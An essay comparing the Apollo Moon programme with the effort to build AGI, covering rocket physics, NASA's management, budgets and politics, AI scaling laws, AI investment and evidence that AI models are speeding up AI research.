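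METR's newer tasks are a better test, because some of them call for judgement that a computer can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. We would expect this if AI owes much of its success to training on problems with checkable answers. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap may eventually close.

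A tree also has a top, so a plateau would be strong evidence of one. METR has seen no slowdown in time horizons, but that is only weak evidence of a rocket, because growth towards a ceiling can look exponential until the ceiling is quite close. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and keeps doubling, while another starts the same way but can never pass 1,000. After the time it takes the first to double five times, they stand at 32 and 31. After ten doublings, they stand at 1,024 and about 506. Since errors in a single horizon can easily exceed a factor of two, even the second gap might escape notice.

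The most direct test is to let AI try the final task, which for AGI means real jobs, and see how much of it gets done. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models work that its own staff do. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well coding agents do the company's own research work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They were good at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. If they completed slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their time horizon for this work was probably a few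 hours at most, far short of 27 hours.

The gap is much wider for work that has to be reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at how long a task can be before AI's success rate falls below 80%, and compared an estimate based on benchmark scores with figures from inside two companies. For September, the estimate was 26.7 hours. OpenAI's figure for its own work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's was about nine minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted.

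His comparison has weaknesses, some of which he discusses. The 26.7 hours is a conversion from a general index of AI capabilities, not a direct measurement by METR. Anthropic has published less about its internal work and may be ahead. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect worker would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. But these objections would have to explain a very large gap, and Epoch AI's trial also supports his conclusion.

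Still, completing nearly half of a set of real research tasks is a partial success at part of the final task, and a monkey climbing a tree achieves nothing comparable. The comparison is also flawed because climbing trees does not help anyone invent a rocket, while AI that does research can help people look for whatever present methods lack. Brooks could therefore be right that AGI needs a new invention but wrong that it is a long way off. METR estimated in November that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. In its evaluation of the company's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

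## What made the Moon landing possible by 1969?

When Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in a speech to Congress on 25 May 1961, the only American who had been to space was Alan Shepard, whose 15-minute flight three weeks earlier had not orbited the Earth. NASA had no rocket big enough for the journey and had not decided which route to take. *Enchanted Rendezvous*, a history of that decision, describes staff at NASA's Langley laboratory in Virginia who at first could not believe that Kennedy was serious about a landing in under nine years.

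Planning for a Moon landing was under way by 1959, as the political scientist John Logsdon describes in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (1970). The Army planned to have a 12-man outpost on the Moon by the end of 1966. NASA's planners chose a landing as their long-term goal in 1959, and by the end of February 1961 a NASA task force had concluded that one was feasible by 1967. The planners had found many things that needed more research, but nothing that had to wait for a scientific discovery.

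### The rocket equation

The most important idea behind the Moon landing was decades old when Kennedy set the deadline. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the equation for rocket flight in 1903. The writer Safi Bahcall told Inside Science's *What Makes a Modern ‘Moonshot’ Successful?* (2019) that people ridiculed Robert Goddard for proposing liquid-fuelled rockets about forty years before Kennedy's speech.

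A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backwards. NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* derives the result from the conservation of momentum. If a rocket of mass *M* throws out a small mass d*m* at speed *v*ₑ, its own speed rises by a small amount d*v*, where:

*M* × d*v* = *v*ₑ × d*m*

The rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so each kilogram of exhaust adds slightly more speed than the one before. Adding up all these small gains over the whole burn gives the rocket equation:

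Δ*v* = *v*ₑ × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the total change in speed, *v*ₑ is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the rocket's mass at the start and end of the burn, and ln is the natural logarithm. The equation leaves out gravity and air resistance, which engineers account for separately.

A spacecraft in orbit around the Earth needs about 3.1 km/s of extra speed to reach the Moon. The figure for Apollo 8, the first crewed flight to go there, was 3.04 km/s, according to Orloff (2024), in *Project Apollo Statistical Tables*. An engine that burns hydrogen and oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.1 km/s. Turning the equation round gives the ratio of the two masses:

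*m*₀ / *m*₁ = e^(3.1 / 4.1) ≈ 2.1

The craft must therefore be about 2.1 times as heavy at the start of the burn as at the end. The Apollo spacecraft weighed around 45 tonnes, and the empty rocket stage that pushed it towards the Moon weighed around 15. Together they weighed around 60 tonnes at the end of the burn, so NASA had to put nearly 130 tonnes into Earth orbit.

Reaching orbit in the first place takes far more fuel. By NASA's rough calculation, propellant makes up about 90% of the weight of a rocket going to orbit. The Saturn V, the rocket NASA built for Apollo, weighed about 2,770 tonnes at launch, and less than 2% of that went on to the Moon. An engineer in 1961 could estimate these quantities with a slide rule before anyone had built the rocket.

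### Choosing a route

NASA considered three main ways of getting there.

- In a direct flight, one gigantic rocket would send up a single craft, which would land on the Moon whole and fly home from there.
- With Earth orbit rendezvous, smaller rockets would carry the parts or fuel into orbit around the Earth, where the crew would put them together before leaving.
- With lunar orbit rendezvous, one rocket would send two craft. The command module would wait in orbit around the Moon while a small lunar module took two of the three astronauts down to the surface and back.

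The small lander was attractive because it saved propellant. Going from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes a velocity change of about 3.9 km/s, and the lunar module's engines produced exhaust at about 3.05 km/s. By the rocket equation, that gives a mass ratio of about 3.6, so every tonne that made the round trip needed about 2.6 tonnes of propellant. The command module, which had a heavy heat shield for the return to Earth, weighed about 5.6 tonnes. Leaving it in lunar orbit saved roughly 14.5 tonnes of propellant there, which reduced the mass needed in Earth orbit by about 31 tonnes.

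This was dangerous because the two craft had to find each other again and dock 380,000 kilometres from Earth, and nobody had ever docked two spacecraft anywhere. A crew that failed to dock in Earth orbit could come straight down, but astronauts who failed to dock at the Moon would die there.

The argument continued after NASA announced its choice of lunar orbit rendezvous in July 1962. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, describes the objections of Lees, an outside expert from the California Institute of Technology. He agreed that all the routes being compared were technically feasible, but preferred Earth orbit rendezvous for its safety, future usefulness and chance of meeting Kennedy's deadline. Joseph Shea, a NASA manager, attributed this to Lees's paid consulting for North American, which was building the command module and disliked the lunar route. The experts agreed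 that workable methods existed and were arguing about which to use.

Logsdon argued in 2011, in *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today*, that Kennedy's deadline pushed NASA towards whichever approach had the best chance of success by 1970. The resulting machines were so specialised for landing on the Moon that NASA had little use for them afterwards.

### What the engineers did not know

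The rocket equation gives the amount of fuel a rocket needs, but not how to burn it without blowing up the engine. This was a serious problem with the F-1, the engine used in the Saturn V's first stage. Each F-1 burned more than two tonnes of propellant a second, and pressure waves in the combustion chamber sometimes grew fast enough to wreck the engine in a fraction of a second. This problem, called combustion instability, destroyed an F-1 on the test stand in June 1962, a year after Kennedy's speech.

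The designers had no theory that showed how to prevent it. They tried one design after another for the injector, the metal plate that sprays fuel and oxygen into the chamber, and added dividers called baffles to break up the waves. To test each design, they set off small bombs in running engines and measured how quickly the disturbance died away. Eventually they had an engine that steadied itself within about a tenth of a second, though they still couldn't fully explain why some designs worked and others didn't.

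Some people also feared that a lander would sink into the Moon's surface, because the astronomer Thomas Gold had suggested that deep dust might cover much of it. The robot probe Surveyor 1 landed on firm ground in June 1966, when the design of the lunar module was already well advanced. Doctors did not know in 1961 whether people could work in weightlessness for the about eight days of a Moon trip. The longest flight in Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space, lasted 34 hours.

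Many details were also missing in 1963, when NASA and its contractors tried to write down what every part of Apollo had to do. They had not studied some systems closely enough to say, and *Chariots for Apollo* reports that they stamped numerous pages "TBD", for "to be determined". In a talk from about 1964, a NASA speaker said the hardest technical task was getting all the systems to work together. The speaker added that recent reviews had found no technical problem that would stop the programme from finishing on time, and none "that is not yielding to hard work".

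"Only engineering" is therefore a poor description of Apollo if it means that success was routine. The historian Thomas Haigh gives a better description in Communications of the ACM, where he argues that Apollo's managers spent money to reduce risk, by pushing existing technologies to levels of performance, reliability or miniaturisation that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Microchips, for example, already existed but were too expensive for most uses on the ground. Each Apollo guidance computer needed about 5,000 of them, and that demand helped cut the price of a chip from around $1,000 to about $20.

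Haigh also argues, much as Armstrong and Sotala did about AI, that nobody can plan a schedule around fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Combustion instability is a hard case for this argument, because the engineers needed a solution they did not have and could not calculate. But they could fire an engine and see within seconds whether a change had helped, and they had several years to keep trying. This kind of research can still fail, but managers can speed it up by paying for more tests.

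### Working back from the deadline

NASA's managers started from the landing date and worked backwards. They worked out when thousands of parts had to be ready for testing, and therefore when contractors had to design and order them. Haigh notes that the managers borrowed much of their method from Cold War weapons projects. PERT, a planning technique that tracks which tasks must finish before others can start, came from the Navy's Polaris missile submarine programme.

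NASA also avoided novelty where it could. Haigh writes that when NASA had two workable ways of doing something, it would choose the better-proven and more expensive one. A NASA account of Apollo's design principles adds that managers approved new development only when it had a clear plan and a suitable backup. Engineers looked for any single part whose failure could end the mission or kill the crew, and worked out where they needed a spare.

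In 1965 and 1966, two-man Gemini crews practised in Earth orbit what Apollo crews would have to do at the Moon. The Apollo flights then added one or two new things at a time.

| Flight | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 6A and 7 | December 1965 | Two crewed craft meet in orbit; one crew stays up for 14 days |
| Gemini 8 | March 1966 | Two craft dock |
| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | The Saturn V flies, without a crew |
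| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | A crew tests the command module in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | A crew orbits the Moon |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | A crew tests the lunar module in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | A crew tests the lunar module in lunar orbit |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Two astronauts land |

The sequence was less cautious than it looks. In autumn 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight at NASA, introduced "all-up testing", which meant flying a rocket with all its real stages from the first launch. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and his team were used to flying a new first stage with dummy stages on top, and adding the real ones on later flights. Mueller's approach would save several flights if everything worked, but if the rocket failed, engineers might find it harder to tell which part had caused the failure. According to a NASA (2023)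 chronology, all-up testing had "a mighty effect" on meeting the deadline.

Mueller (1963), in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, told his managers to plan for a crew after two successful flights, while the official schedule would show the first crew on the seventh Saturn V. The third Saturn V carried the first crew, and the sixth launched Apollo 11. The second flight, in April 1968, was not a clear success. The rocket shook violently, two engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. NASA's engineers found the causes and tested fixes on the ground. In August, with the lunar module running late, managers decided to fly the next Saturn V without one, and four months later it took three men to the Moon.

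The Soviet failure shows that knowing the physics was not enough. Soviet engineers had the same equation and a head start in space, and they built a Moon rocket of similar size, the N1. Its first stage had 30 engines, and the programme had no stand for firing them all together before a launch. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and the Soviet government cancelled the programme.

### Money and people

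Apollo cost $24 billion, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012). It employed around 400,000 people and involved about 20,000 companies, universities and government agencies. Logsdon puts the cost at $151 billion in 2010 dollars, over five times that of the Manhattan Project. Other conversions give higher figures because they adjust for inflation differently.

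Kennedy almost quadrupled NASA's budget by approving an 89% increase and, a year later, another of 101%. At its peak in the mid-1960s, NASA received more than 4% of all federal spending. That figure covers the whole agency, though people often give it as Apollo's share. *Searching for Order*, a history of the spacecraft programme, reports that Apollo took more than $2.5 billion in 1965 and over $3 billion in each of the next few years, when NASA was getting a little over $5 billion a year. Apollo therefore probably accounted for about 2.5% of federal spending at its peak.

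Apollo's final cost was lower than some early estimates, which is unusual for a project of its size. President Eisenhower's science advisers had told him that a landing would cost between $34 billion and $46 billion, and Kennedy's budget director warned that it could exceed $40 billion. Those estimates may have covered more than Apollo itself. But Kennedy heard high figures before he decided to go ahead, so he didn't base his decision on an unrealistically low one.

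### What officials thought of the chances

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Two days later Kennedy asked his advisers whether the United States could catch up anywhere. NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden, suggested a crash programme to land on the Moon, but Logsdon records that its head, James Webb, was cautious. On 22 April, NASA told Vice President Lyndon Johnson that the country had "a chance" of being first if it made a determined effort, possibly in 1967.

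Von Braun was more confident a week later. He told Johnson that the United States had "an excellent chance" of beating the Soviet Union to a landing, because the Soviets would need rockets ten times as capable as the ones they had. Neither country was close to a landing, so the Americans had time to catch up. He thought they could land in 1967 or 1968 with an all-out effort.

Webb later wrote to Kennedy about whether to bring forward the target date, then late 1967. In the letter, which NASA has published, he said the chance of meeting dates set so far ahead was "no better than fifty-fifty", but he called the odds of landing within the decade "excellent". He explained that managers should set a date that was difficult but not impossible, and schedule the work against it to keep everyone moving.

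NASA was working towards a landing by the end of 1967, about six and a half years after Kennedy's speech. It took a little over eight years, or about a quarter longer. That is proportionally a smaller overrun than the students' theses had in the planning fallacy experiments. Apollo is remembered as punctual because Kennedy's public deadline was two years after NASA's internal target, and the landing met it with less than six months left.

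Webb also became less confident. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts that after Congress cut NASA's budget request by more than 10% in 1963, he would no longer assure members of Congress that a landing within the decade was likely. In spring 1964 he told them only that it was possible if everything went well. The NASA talk that found no serious technical obstacle dates from around the same time, so officials could be sure that the engineering was sound and still doubt the date.

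One success can't show whether "excellent" or "possible" was the better estimate. Later events suggest that luck played some part. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon, and the crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 had gone to the Moon without a lunar module, so the same explosion on that flight would almost certainly have killed its crew and might have caused NASA to miss its deadline.

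### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire in their command module killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a countdown rehearsal on the ground. The cabin was full of pure oxygen, in which materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut.

The investigators blamed the oxygen, poor wiring and the lack of a quick way out, among other failures of management. NASA did not fly another crew for 20 months. In a speech that Haigh quotes, Gene Kranz, a flight director at mission control, told his team that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule", that they had shut out the problems they saw every day, and that "not one of us stood up and said, 'Dammit, stop!'"

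Webb had wanted a difficult date because it would drive the work, and Kranz's account suggests that it also discouraged people from raising problems. The pressure that helped NASA reach the Moon on time was partly responsible for the Apollo 1 fire. NASA could go 20 months without a crewed flight and still meet Kennedy's deadline because it could keep testing rockets without astronauts, and because the deadline was almost three years away at the time of the fire.

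### Why the country paid for it

Technical feasibility had not been enough under Eisenhower, who refused in December 1960 to approve any project aimed at a landing. Logsdon concluded that a decision like Kennedy's, if it is to succeed, needs four conditions:

- Leaders must know, with a high degree of probability, that the goal is technologically feasible when they commit to it.
- There must have been enough political debate to show who supports the goal, who opposes it and how strong each side is.
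- Some dramatic event, such as a crisis, must make action politically possible.
- The people in power must favour large government projects with distant rewards, and have the skill to choose the right moment.

The dramatic event was Gagarin's flight in 1961. Five days later, Cuban exiles trained by the United States landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's army defeated them within days. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen told Logsdon that the two events had shown the president that prestige mattered in world affairs. Politicians had already been arguing about space for more than three years, and both Kennedy and Johnson were willing to spend money on it.

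Kennedy asked Johnson to find a space programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, recalled him saying that he would have preferred something more useful on Earth if it had been just as dramatic and convincing. Kennedy's advisers compared several goals and recommended the one they thought American engineers could reach first, so Apollo was far from a random sample of difficult goals.

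Political support for Apollo nearly ran out before the rockets were ready. By 1963 many scientists, liberals and Republicans were attacking the cost, and Kennedy ordered three reviews of the programme that year. The last considered slowing it down or cancelling it. In September he proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. His assassination in November ended that idea and turned Apollo into a memorial to him, which made it much harder to cancel.

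Logsdon's list is based on a single case, and he changed his mind about how widely it applied. In 1970 he thought the approach could also work for pollution, transport and parts of housing and health care, wherever engineers knew that a solution was feasible. By 2011 he thought the Moon landing might have been unique. He wrote that it had needed "no major technological innovations and no changes in human behavior", only a very expensive use of what people already knew in 1961. He could think of few other goals, if any, that fitted this description.

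## In what ways is building AGI like Apollo, and in what ways is it not?

If Logsdon was right that the Moon landing needed only a very expensive use of existing knowledge, the comparison with AGI depends mostly on how much AI's developers already know. It also depends on whether they would recognise success, whether they can divide up the work, and who pays for it. The two efforts differ most in how well the underlying theory is understood and how clearly success is defined. Spending on AI has already far exceeded spending on Apollo, and AI researchers, unlike rocket engineers, can use each model to help build the next.

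### What NASA could calculate

In *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans calls Apollo his preferred analogy for AGI and uses it to show how little anyone knows about AI. NASA's engineers had theories of gravity and rockets, and knew how far they had to go. Evans writes that Isaac Newton, given the Saturn rocket's weight, thrust and fuel, could in principle have worked out whether it would reach the Moon. "We have no equivalents here," he adds. Nobody knows why large language models work so well, how big they can get or how far they still have to go.

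Evans's answer to whether the models will reach AGI is "Maybe, yes!", and he does not conclude that it is a long way off. Developers keep making the models bigger, he writes, and "they do seem to be getting close". He considers the suggestion that AI is at an early, experimental stage, like physics when Galileo was making observations that Newton had yet to explain. But even if people can see the rocket going up, he writes, "we don't know how far away the moon is".

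He credits Apollo's engineers with a theory of what keeps an engine from blowing up, but the designers of the F-1 had none and found a cure by trial and error. That part of Apollo was quite like AI research, in which developers change something, run a test and keep what works. But NASA could calculate that five working F-1s would lift a rocket big enough for the mission. AI developers who find a better way to train a model can't calculate whether it will be enough for AGI, or how many more improvements they will need.

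John McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed 1.7 Einsteins and then 0.3 of the Manhattan Project. In the same article, which Muehlhauser found, he called for "conceptual breakthroughs" and guessed that the work would take between five and 500 years. McCarthy put theory before money, and the order matters because a crash programme that starts before the ideas exist may spend its money on bigger versions of the wrong machine.

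Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that when the Manhattan Project began in 1942, it could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics and needed to add very little. They argue that AI has no such foundation, because nobody understands the principles of intelligence in animals or machines. People who expect AGI soon can answer that the fundamental discoveries in AI have already been made and that what remains is mostly engineering. Their best evidence is the scaling laws.

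### Do scaling laws play the part of the rocket equation?

A language model learns by guessing the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. Its error, which researchers call the loss, is high when it gave a low probability to the token that really came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

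*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is how many adjustable numbers the model contains, and *D* is how many tokens it learns from. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however big the model became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. DeepMind's own model Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives:

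*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The computing power needed for training grows roughly in proportion to *N* times *D*. Making both ten times larger therefore takes a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to about 1.81. The probability the model gives to the right token would typically rise from 14% to 16%. A model of unlimited size would reach about 18%.

Predicting a large model's performance from smaller ones resembles using the rocket equation in that it lets engineers calculate before they build. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. Such forecasts are useful to a company about to spend a very large sum on one training run.

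The rocket equation follows from the conservation of momentum and holds for any rocket, while the scaling law is a curve fitted to one way of training models. When researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data and refitted the curve in 2024, they got noticeably different constants. The formula also leaves out the later stage of training on problems with checkable answers, which has produced much of the recent progress.

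The biggest difference is that AGI has no known target. NASA knew that a spacecraft needed about 3.1 km/s of extra speed to get from Earth orbit to the Moon, and could use that figure in the rocket equation. Nobody knows what loss would amount to AGI, or whether any loss would. A loss of 1.81 is not enough to tell whether a model can keep a company's accounts. Even OpenAI found some abilities hard to predict. On one reasoning test, earlier models had done worse as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern. The scaling laws give good reason to expect that more computing power will lower a model's loss, but predicting that lower loss will lead to AGI requires other evidence.

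### Recognising the finish

When Apollo 11 landed, NASA knew that it had reached the Moon. Martin and Halina make the same point about the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, after which everyone on the project knew that they had succeeded. Researchers have no such test for AGI. They have argued for years about which animals count as intelligent and which experiments would show it, and Martin and Halina expect the same trouble with machines. Jensen Huang declared twice in one year that AGI had arrived, which suggests that they were right.

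Evans thinks the standard for AGI may keep changing. He cites an old joke that "AI" means whatever doesn't work yet, because once it works people call it software. He suggests the same could happen to "AGI", with people deciding that some future chatbot is also "just software".

This problem can be exaggerated. Kennedy chose his goal from several candidates, and AI researchers could agree on one too, such as passing Shane Legg's test, in which teams spend months looking for a system's weaknesses. A vague definition can delay the announcement of AGI without delaying its development. If a system could do all the work of an office, the employer would see the effect on its payroll, whether or not researchers called the system AGI.

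The lack of a clear end point is a bigger problem for planning. NASA's managers could work backwards from the Moon landing, but nobody can work backwards from "general intelligence" without first saying what it consists of.

### Dividing up the work

A 2020 blog post, *AGI and Superintelligence vs. Humans on Mars*, contrasts AGI with a crewed trip to Mars. Mars planners can compare what astronauts and robots have already done with what the trip would require, and see what is missing. The post argues that no such comparison is possible for AI. Translation programs were already impressive in 2020, but nobody could tell from their results what a program would still need to be fit for legal documents. The post concludes that arguments about AGI are more like science fiction than feasibility studies.

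Researchers have since made some progress on such a list. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, test ten domains, and others test separate parts of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. In 2024 AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time, and fifteen months later they had nearly solved the test. Reproducing a result is much easier than having a new idea, but a researcher has to be able to do both.

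Apollo's engineers had a design for the whole craft, and they knew that with a good enough engine, lander, computer and heat shield it could land on the Moon and return. Nobody has shown that a machine with a passing score in each of the ten domains could hold down a job. Averaging the scores can also mislead. GPT-5 scored 57% overall despite a severe gap in long-term memory. By the same method, a spacecraft with nine excellent systems and no heat shield could score about 90%, yet it could not bring its crew home safely.

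AI developers may have less need to divide the work, though. A single round of training can improve a model's translation, programming and mathematics together, whereas improving Apollo's heat shield did not improve its engines. Developers can also earn money from a model with serious gaps while they work on those gaps.

### More money than Apollo

Published comparisons of AI spending with Apollo's disagree partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI puts the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of American GDP and NASA's at 0.8%, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy. NASA's figure also includes spending on satellites, probes and aircraft research. For Apollo alone, the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives a peak of 0.4%, in 1966. Chessen and Martell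 quote 0.4% as though Apollo cost that much every year, but its average over fourteen budget years was less than half the peak.

The AI figures also have problems. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) adds up the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. The total was about $97 billion in 2020 and passed $400 billion in 2025, and he expects more than $800 billion in 2026. These totals include things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, as well as buildings outside the United States, but they leave out what other companies spend.

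| Spending | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo alone | Peak year | 0.4% |
| All of NASA | Peak year | 0.8% |
| Apollo alone | Average, 1960–1973 | Under 0.2% |
| Five technology companies, all capital spending | 2025 | About 1.3% |
| Five technology companies, all capital spending | 2026 (projected) | About 2.5% |
| AI data centres and their power supply in the US | Average, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% |

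On any of these measures, AI is now the larger effort. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the projected American construction would be bigger, relative to the economy, than the country's canal, railway, electricity or motorway booms. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026), citing a Reuters analysis, reports that investors have put nearly $1.6 trillion into AI since 2013, while Apollo cost $250–300 billion in today's money. The same article puts the Manhattan Project at about $36 billion. McCarthy's 0.3 of a Manhattan Project would therefore come to about $11 billion, which the five companies spend in about five days at the 2026 rate.

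Anyone who argues that AGI must come because AI has had five or six times Apollo's money assumes that AGI is at most five or six times as hard as a Moon landing, and nobody has measured their relative difficulty. Spending shows how hard people are trying, and much of this money goes on computers that answer customers' questions today, with no direct connection to AGI. The Congressional Research Service found that the US government spent more on energy technology between 1974 and 2008 than on Apollo, $118 billion against $98 billion in 2008 dollars, with less success by most accounts. The energy programme pursued several goals that sometimes conflicted, and the technologies it developed had to sell commercially.

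### One customer or several rivals

AI products also have to sell. The government was the only customer for Apollo and for the atomic bomb, but AI companies compete for paying users and keep secrets from one another. Martin and Halina note that the Manhattan Project put most of the relevant experts to work on one goal, under military secrecy, and that few people in AI would accept such an arrangement. They think AI is more like the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece while people argued over its form and who should control it.

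Rival companies waste effort when they solve the same problem in secret, but they also make independent attempts, so one company's mistake does not end the whole enterprise. Their customers provide money that no legislature can cut. AI companies may instead be vulnerable to their lenders, as Apollo was to Congress. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the five companies' capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time, so they increasingly depend on leases, joint ventures and private credit. If investors lose patience before AGI arrives, the money could disappear as quickly as NASA's did.

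In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated that if the government pooled the country's AI computing power in one project, that project would have four or five times as much as the largest existing one. This would bring growth in training compute forward by about a year. Epoch estimated that if the project also received the share of GDP that NASA had at its peak, it could train a model by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, some two years ahead of the trend. Companies have since passed that level of spending without a national project, though their computers are still divided among them. Reaching that scale two years early would not necessarily bring AGI forward by as much.

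Chessen and Martell want a national programme for a different reason. They argue that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, and they point to nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in seventy years but which people still associate with the bomb. They also think the advantage will go to the country that uses AI most widely, as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies, and they reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that wins a contest by existing. Their programme would therefore help small businesses adopt AI, much as government advisers once helped farmers adopt new methods. It would also fund research into alternatives to the type of neural network that companies now favour, in case progress with the present method stops.

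These may be good policies, but they have little to do with how Apollo reached the Moon. Apollo had one goal and a deadline, and NASA gave up future usefulness to meet them. Chessen and Martell's programme has at least seven aims, from medical care to diplomacy with China, and no single endpoint like the Moon landing. By the Congressional Research Service's criteria, it looks more like the energy programme. It borrows Apollo's openness and popularity, which helped sustain Apollo's funding, but lacks the narrow focus that made the schedule possible.

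### Machines that help to build their successors

The most important difference between building AGI and Apollo may be that AI models now help people build the next model. They write code, run experiments and analyse the results, whereas a finished Saturn V could not help anyone design a better rocket.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A small METR team worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen of its staff and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. On an index combining many benchmark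 scores, the estimate was 1.9 times, but it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team was confident the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. Outsiders can't check most of this because, METR says, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help competitors.

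Doubling the overall pace would take much more than a doubling of what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She made the 2020 biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, though she had no part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power for training and through better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total:

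½ + (3 × ½) = 2

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers to test their ideas on. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done, so tripling the rate with the same computers takes nine times the work. Under other plausible assumptions, Cotra gets four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

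The computers for experiments may not have stayed the same, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test will buy more computers to test them. He uses a similar model:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If research computing stayed fixed, labour would have to rise more than sevenfold to triple the rate of progress. If labour and computing both tripled, progress would triple too, and the extra computing would account for 45% of the acceleration. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration at under half, rather than 80%.

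Either share is far more help than Apollo's engineers had from their rockets. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the research that produces their successors, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

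Well-informed people underestimated this development too. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's figure is right and the pace holds, work that would have taken twenty years at the old rate will take ten. That shortens the wait for AGI however much work remains, at least for the parts of the work with clear measures of success.

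### Arriving and arriving safely

NASA's stated goal was to land Americans on the Moon and return them safely to Earth, so a landing that stranded the crew would have been a failure. The usual definitions of AGI cover only what the machine can do, so a company could meet them with a system it could not control. Evans names this difference in risk as the flaw in his own analogy, because a failure of Apollo could not have ended humanity, even in theory.

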